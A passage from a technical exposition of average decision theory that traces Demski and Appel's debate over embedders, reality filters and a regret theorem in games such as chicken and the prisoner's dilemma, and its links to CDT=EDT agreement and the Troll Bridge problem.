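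The argument depends on what Spoofer returns for ADT. Demski's answer was the real payoff, but Appel's is 1. Appel attributes the difference to Demski's argument using the name "ADT" for two different agents. The real player 2 chooses among all three embedders, while the player 2 inside Spoofer has only one, which contains whoever is in the other car. This simpler player 2 learns to swerve against an ADT agent that always goes straight, so feeding ADT into Spoofer doesn't reproduce the real game.

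The ADT co-inventor who objected to the evil problem challenged this argument too. The limit that rules out the evil problem for the original ADT also rules out chicken, but one can give both players the same fixed accuracy parameter and write that parameter into the embedders. The commenter then described an embedder in which the opponent is ADT and "knows who you are". This embedder returns a high payoff when given a bot that never swerves. It is the real game when given ADT, so it always passes the filter, and ADT never swerves.

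Appel answered that the phrase could mean two things. If the opponent is simply ADT, as in Delusion, then an agent that always goes straight will find that swerving looks better. If the opponent responds to whatever strategy goes in, the inductor will learn that ADT and the never-swerving bot make the same move every round. It will come to expect a payoff of 1 for both, and the embedder will fail because the actual payoff is 0.

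The commenter had meant an opponent that responds to its input, and objected that Appel was "embedding actions rather than agents". An embedder that takes a whole program as input can return 1 for the bot and 0 for ADT, even if both provably go straight forever. Its payoff for ADT provably equals the real payoff, so the inductor must assign the two the same value, and repeated crashes don't disqualify the embedder.

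That reply is correct for embedders that read programs, and Demski did define his three embedders as taking agents as input. But it doesn't work for Appel's version of ADT, where an embedder receives only a move. In that version, ADT going straight and the bot going straight are the same input, so no embedder can treat them differently.

For the 2016 version, Appel recalled the theorem's continuity condition, which would require an embedder to give ADT and the bot nearly the same payoff. The commenter agreed that this rules out the embedder in question, and concluded that the answer might depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders. The optimality proof can't cover a game with a discontinuous embedder, but DDT's steps can run without continuity. Appel accepted that the two formulations differed enough that the write-up needed to make the difference clearer.

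So Demski's argument fails against ADT as either document defines it, but succeeds if the embedders may depend on who is acting as well as on what they do. Restricting an agent to continuous embedders rules out that dependence, but it also prevents the agent from representing some opponents correctly. For example, an opponent that can read source code might well give way to a program that can't swerve and stand firm against one that can.

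Appel's rebuttal also falls short because it shows that ADT won't settle on going straight every round, but not that ADT will settle on swerving. Suppose Spoofer is gone and ADT has started to swerve. Delusion now returns 1 for "always straight", since its player 2 is an ADT agent and ADT agents swerve. Delusion still matches reality when its input is ADT, so it passes the filter. Its value of 1 is higher than the 0.8 from Copy, so optimism pulls ADT back toward going straight.

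If *s* is the probability that ADT goes straight, Delusion gives 1 − *s* for "always straight". ADT goes straight when *s* is below 0.2 and swerves when *s* is above 0.2, so *s* stays near 0.2. The real players are identical and make the same move, so they crash in about a fifth of rounds and average 0.64 instead of 0.8. Appel also found occasional crashes of this kind in a version of the game with a randomizing strategy. These crashes don't require a Spoofer or a discontinuous embedder.

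## Attempts at repair and what they showed about counterfactuals

Appel's game of chicken with a randomizing strategy leaves out Spoofer. ADT can copy "always straight", "always swerve" or a strategy that consults a random number generator and swerves 90% of the time. The game's only embedders are Copy, which puts the input strategy in both cars, and Delusion, which always puts ADT in the other car. The payoffs are the same as before.

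### A crash without Spoofer

In Copy, both players follow the same strategy but draw their random numbers separately. If each swerves with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*. The maximum is 0.81, at *p* = 0.9, slightly more than the 0.8 from always swerving. No other mixture does better, so adding more randomizing strategies to the list changes nothing.

ADT can't settle on Copy. If it predictably used Copy, it would swerve 90% of the time, and Delusion would then return 0.9 for "always straight". Delusion passes the reality filter, so ADT would switch to it.

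ADT can't settle on Delusion either. As in the simpler game, its probability of going straight would hover around 0.2, where the best payoff in Delusion is 0.8. Copy offers 0.81, so ADT would switch back. (Appel's post gives the probability of going straight as 0.8, but that is the probability of swerving.)

Appel proposed an equilibrium in which ADT uses Copy on 90% of rounds and Delusion on 10%, in an order that the inductor can't predict. The value of "always straight" in Delusion is then the chance that player 2 swerves, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That equals the best value in Copy, so neither embedder has the lead. But the two real players run the same program and always pick the same embedder. When they pick Delusion, both go straight and crash. ADT therefore averages

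0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729,

although it expects 0.81 from whichever embedder it picks. An agent that always swerved would get 0.8. Appel was moderately sure that this is the only equilibrium, but had no proof.

The game also blocked Appel's attempt to prove that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT eventually does as well as an SADT agent built for any embedder that survives the filter. The attempted proof works when one embedder clearly has the highest value, because a trader can then profit from the overestimate. When several embedders are nearly tied, the trader can't predict which one ADT will pick, so it has to make bets that are void unless ADT picks a particular one. The prices of those conditional bets can differ from the ordinary prices. In chicken, going straight in Delusion is worth 0.81 on average, but nothing on the rounds when ADT picks Delusion.

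ADT has similar trouble in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, which introduced average decision theory, Demski remarks that ADT doesn't learn the counterfactual structure one would want in this game. He doesn't derive this, but the reasoning about chicken suggests how to reconstruct the argument.

With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, Copy returns 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If ADT cooperates with probability *c*, an embedder that holds the opponent fixed as ADT returns 2*c* for cooperating and 2*c* + 1 for defecting. Both embedders match reality when ADT is the input. When *c* is above 0.5, the highest payoff is the fixed-opponent embedder's for defecting, so ADT defects. When *c* is below 0.5, the highest is Copy's for cooperating, so ADT cooperates. *c* therefore stays near 0.5. Since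 the identical players always make the same move, they average 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get by always cooperating.

### Two stricter filters

In October 2018, in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Appel combined two stricter filters. (EDT and CDT are evidential and causal decision theory.)

The original reality filter compares overall averages, so an embedder can pass by being too high on some rounds and too low on others. Appel's conditional reality filter makes the comparison separately for the rounds on which ADT picks each embedder *F*. An embedder *E* passes if

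Σ P(ADT picks *F*) × |𝔼[*E*(ADT) | ADT picks *F*] − 𝔼[*U* | ADT picks *F*]| < δ,

where the sum runs over every *F* on the list. All the embedders that pass then agree about what ADT earns when it picks any embedder that it picks reasonably often. This isn't enough for chicken. Copy and Delusion both return 0.81 for ADT on the rounds when it picks Copy and 0 on the rounds when it picks Delusion, and both figures are correct.

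The other filter tests the value that attracted ADT to the embedder in the first place. It requires

P(ADT picks *E*) × |𝔼[*E*(SADT(*E*))] − 𝔼[*E*(ADT) | ADT picks *E*]| < δ.

The first expectation is causal because it puts the recommended action into the embedder and reads off the payoff. The second is evidential because it puts in ADT itself and conditions on ADT taking that action. In Appel's equilibrium, Delusion has a causal expectation of 0.81 and an evidential expectation of 0. ADT picks Delusion 10% of the time, so the weighted gap is 0.081, and Delusion fails once the tolerance δ is smaller than that. For Copy, both expectations are 0.81. As the tolerance shrinks, the share of rounds on which ADT can use Delusion approaches zero, and ADT's average payoff approaches 0.81.

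Weighting the gap by the probability of picking *E* protects embedders that ADT hasn't tried. Otherwise, a rich trader could use the trick from the five-and-ten problem to keep ADT from ever picking *E*, with bets that are always void. The weight for an untried embedder is close to zero, so a nonsensical conditional expectation does no harm. The embedder passes the filter, and DDT evaluates it by the ordinary expectation *𝔼*[*E*(SADT(*E*))].

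Appel's filter also avoids the drawback of the test Demski proposed in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which could leave an agent taking the $5 forever. The filter accepts the accurate embedder because the agent almost never picks it, and the embedder's higher value then leads the agent to try the $10.

### The regret theorem

With both filters in place, Appel proved a version of the missing theorem. Suppose the list contains an embedder *E* that meets four conditions:

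1. The inductor's estimates of the real payoff *U* are correct on average in the long run.
2. Its estimates of what SADT(*E*) would earn in *E* are also correct on average in the long run.
3. *E* passes the conditional reality filter in the limit.
4. *E* passes the filter for causal and evidential agreement in the limit.

ADT then has sublinear regret relative to SADT(*E*), which means that its average shortfall per round disappears in the long run.

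Condition 1 is fairly mild because the agent learns its payoff after every round. Condition 2 is stricter because the agent may only rarely find out what SADT(*E*) would have earned. Condition 4 can fail even for an embedder that describes every actual round correctly, as Delusion does. But Appel noted that in the known toy games where this happens, another equally accurate embedder satisfies the condition. In that embedder, the opponent responds to the agent's choice, as player 2 does in Copy.

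The proof first splits the expected payoff according to which embedder ADT picks:

𝔼[*U*] ≈ Σ P(ADT picks *F*) × 𝔼[*U* | ADT picks *F*].

If some *F* clearly fails a filter, its score is zero, while *E* passes and offers more than zero. A trader can then profit by betting that ADT won't pick *F*, so the inductor can give *F* a substantial probability only finitely many times. (If *E* offers almost nothing, there is almost nothing to regret.) For every other *F* that ADT has a real chance of picking,

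𝔼[*U* | ADT picks *F*] ≈ 𝔼[*F*(ADT) | ADT picks *F*] ≈ 𝔼[*F*(SADT(*F*))] ≳ 𝔼[*E*(SADT(*E*))].

The first approximation follows from the conditional reality filter, and the second follows from the agreement filter. The inequality holds because DDT is optimistic and would have picked *E* if *E* had offered clearly more. Averaging over the embedders shows that ADT's expected payoff is at least about what SADT(*E*) would get, and conditions 1 and 2 extend this result from estimated payoffs to actual ones.

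The theorem covers only a fixed, finite list. Appel wanted a slowly growing list, so that ADT could eventually learn any sufficiently well-behaved computable environment, but found four obstacles:

- The step that splits up 𝔼[*U*] relies on a guarantee about trades with a bounded number of shares, and a growing list needs more and more shares.
- The profit from betting against a failed embedder shrinks as the list grows, possibly too quickly to force the market to correct itself.
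- The tolerances have to shrink faster to keep the combined errors small.
- Faster-shrinking tolerances make it harder for the true embedder to pass, which is already a problem with a finite list.

Appel considered the last of these the largest.

### Does the repaired agent still beat LIDT?

In a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Demski said he knew of no example where the repaired ADT does better than LIDT. He reasoned that the inductor's own expected payoff for each action can serve as an embedder, and that it always passes both filters. A rival embedder can pass only if it agrees with the inductor about the payoff of the action it recommends. It can disagree about other actions, but it can't offer a higher payoff than the LIDT-like embedder, so ADT's optimism doesn't favor it.

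Agent Simulates Predictor shows how much ADT could lose this way. Payoffs are in millions of dollars, and *q* is both the predictor's forecast and ADT's actual probability of taking action 1. The right embedder returns 1 for "always take action 1", but ADT gets only *q* on the rounds when it follows that advice. Weighted by the probability of those rounds, the gap is *q*(1 − *q*). The shortsighted embedder, which holds the forecast fixed, returns *q* + 0.001 for action 2. ADT gets exactly that when it takes action 2, so this embedder passes at any *q*.

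With the original filter, the right embedder took over whenever *q* fell below 0.999, which kept ADT's losses small. With the new filter, the weighted gap at that point is about 0.001. Once the tolerance drops below that, the right embedder fails the filter at the point where it would have taken over. ADT then keeps taking action 2, *q* falls close to zero, and ADT loses nearly the whole million, as LIDT does. The repair therefore bears out Demski's earlier suspicion that a better filter would turn ADT into something like LIDT.

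The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares ADT only with SADT on an embedder that passes the filters. Demski objected to that standard because SADT may itself take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't foresee exploration, so matching SADT doesn't show much. He thought a comparison with other agents, like the one in the original ADT paper, was more relevant.

### Agreement as a test of counterfactuals

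Copy and Delusion both correctly describe every round that two ADT agents actually play, but they predict different payoffs for "always straight." More rounds can't show which prediction is right, so an agent choosing between such embedders needs some standard besides fit with its history.

Demski had already questioned whether there is one right embedder to find. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), he worked out how an agent could choose its policy after only a little computation, the repair a commenter later suggested for counterfactual mugging. At that early stage the inductor, which acts as the embedder, hasn't settled what the predictor will do. Its estimate of the prediction therefore still varies with the policy, and the agent gets Agent Simulates Predictor right. But stopping the inductor at different times gives different counterfactuals, and Demski saw no principled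 way to call one of them correct.

Agreement between causal and evidential expectations seemed a less arbitrary standard. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) proposed that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals. He imagined a guessing game in which the opponent sees the agent's move first, so the agent always gets 0 but would always have gotten 1 from the other action. A causal agent comes to expect 1/2 from each action, so it turns down a sure 1/4 to keep playing. An evidential agent expects 0 from playing and takes the 1/4. Demski writes that the evidential agent keeps playing, which must be a slip. In the evil problem, SADT makes the same mistake as the causal agent.

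Demski put the case more strongly in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), arguing that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, someone can offer it bets that it will accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, however, he had wondered how much weight such arguments deserve, since causal and evidential agents both make plans they later want to abandon.

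In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, Demski assumes that nothing influences an agent's action except its decision about how to randomize, and calls this the shakiest of his four assumptions. A commenter objected that two distant copies of a deterministic agent will make the same choice, though neither choice can cause the other. Demski replied that he meant logical causation, under which an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy. That reply favors Copy over Delusion, but largely because of how it defines causation.

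We also learn little from agreement about actions that an agent never takes. In Demski's example, XOR blackmail, a causal agent refuses to pay and an evidential agent pays, yet each correctly forecasts the result of its own action. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* argues that with enough self-knowledge, both kinds of agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

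A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes helped change Demski's mind. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. LIDT therefore never sees what happens when it finds the large box full and takes both, and a rich trader can make it believe anything about that case. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski noticed that the agent does have relevant evidence. It can calculate what its program would do on seeing a full box, and on rounds when the program would take both, it can observe that the large box is empty. He hadn't found an algorithm that used this evidence properly, and he later withdrew his support for the post's general direction. He still credited ADT with treating decision theory as a matter of learning over time.

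The Troll Bridge problem is a more direct challenge to agreement. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only when exploring, the troll would destroy the bridge, and crossing would indeed lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it refuses to cross, even though it could have crossed safely by deciding to. Policy selection also fails here, however early it stops the inductor, as long as the stopping time keeps growing.

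In 2021, Demski suggested making counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in real situations without calculating one from the other. The agent could then still expect 10 from crossing even if it supposed it had proved crossing was bad. It would still cross under that supposition, so the proof would fail. Demski had not yet built a theory that worked this way.

In the later paper *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport use conditional expectations directly to study when an agent would have no reason to rewrite its own decision procedure. They consider an updateless agent that picks a whole policy by its expected payoff under the agent's original beliefs. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself if payoffs depend only on its outward behavior. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they must also assume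 that its separate choices can't trap it in a poor overall policy. Demski and his coauthors concede that their proof relies too heavily on this assumption. Their theorems also take the agent's original beliefs as given, whereas ADT was meant to learn its counterfactuals from experience.
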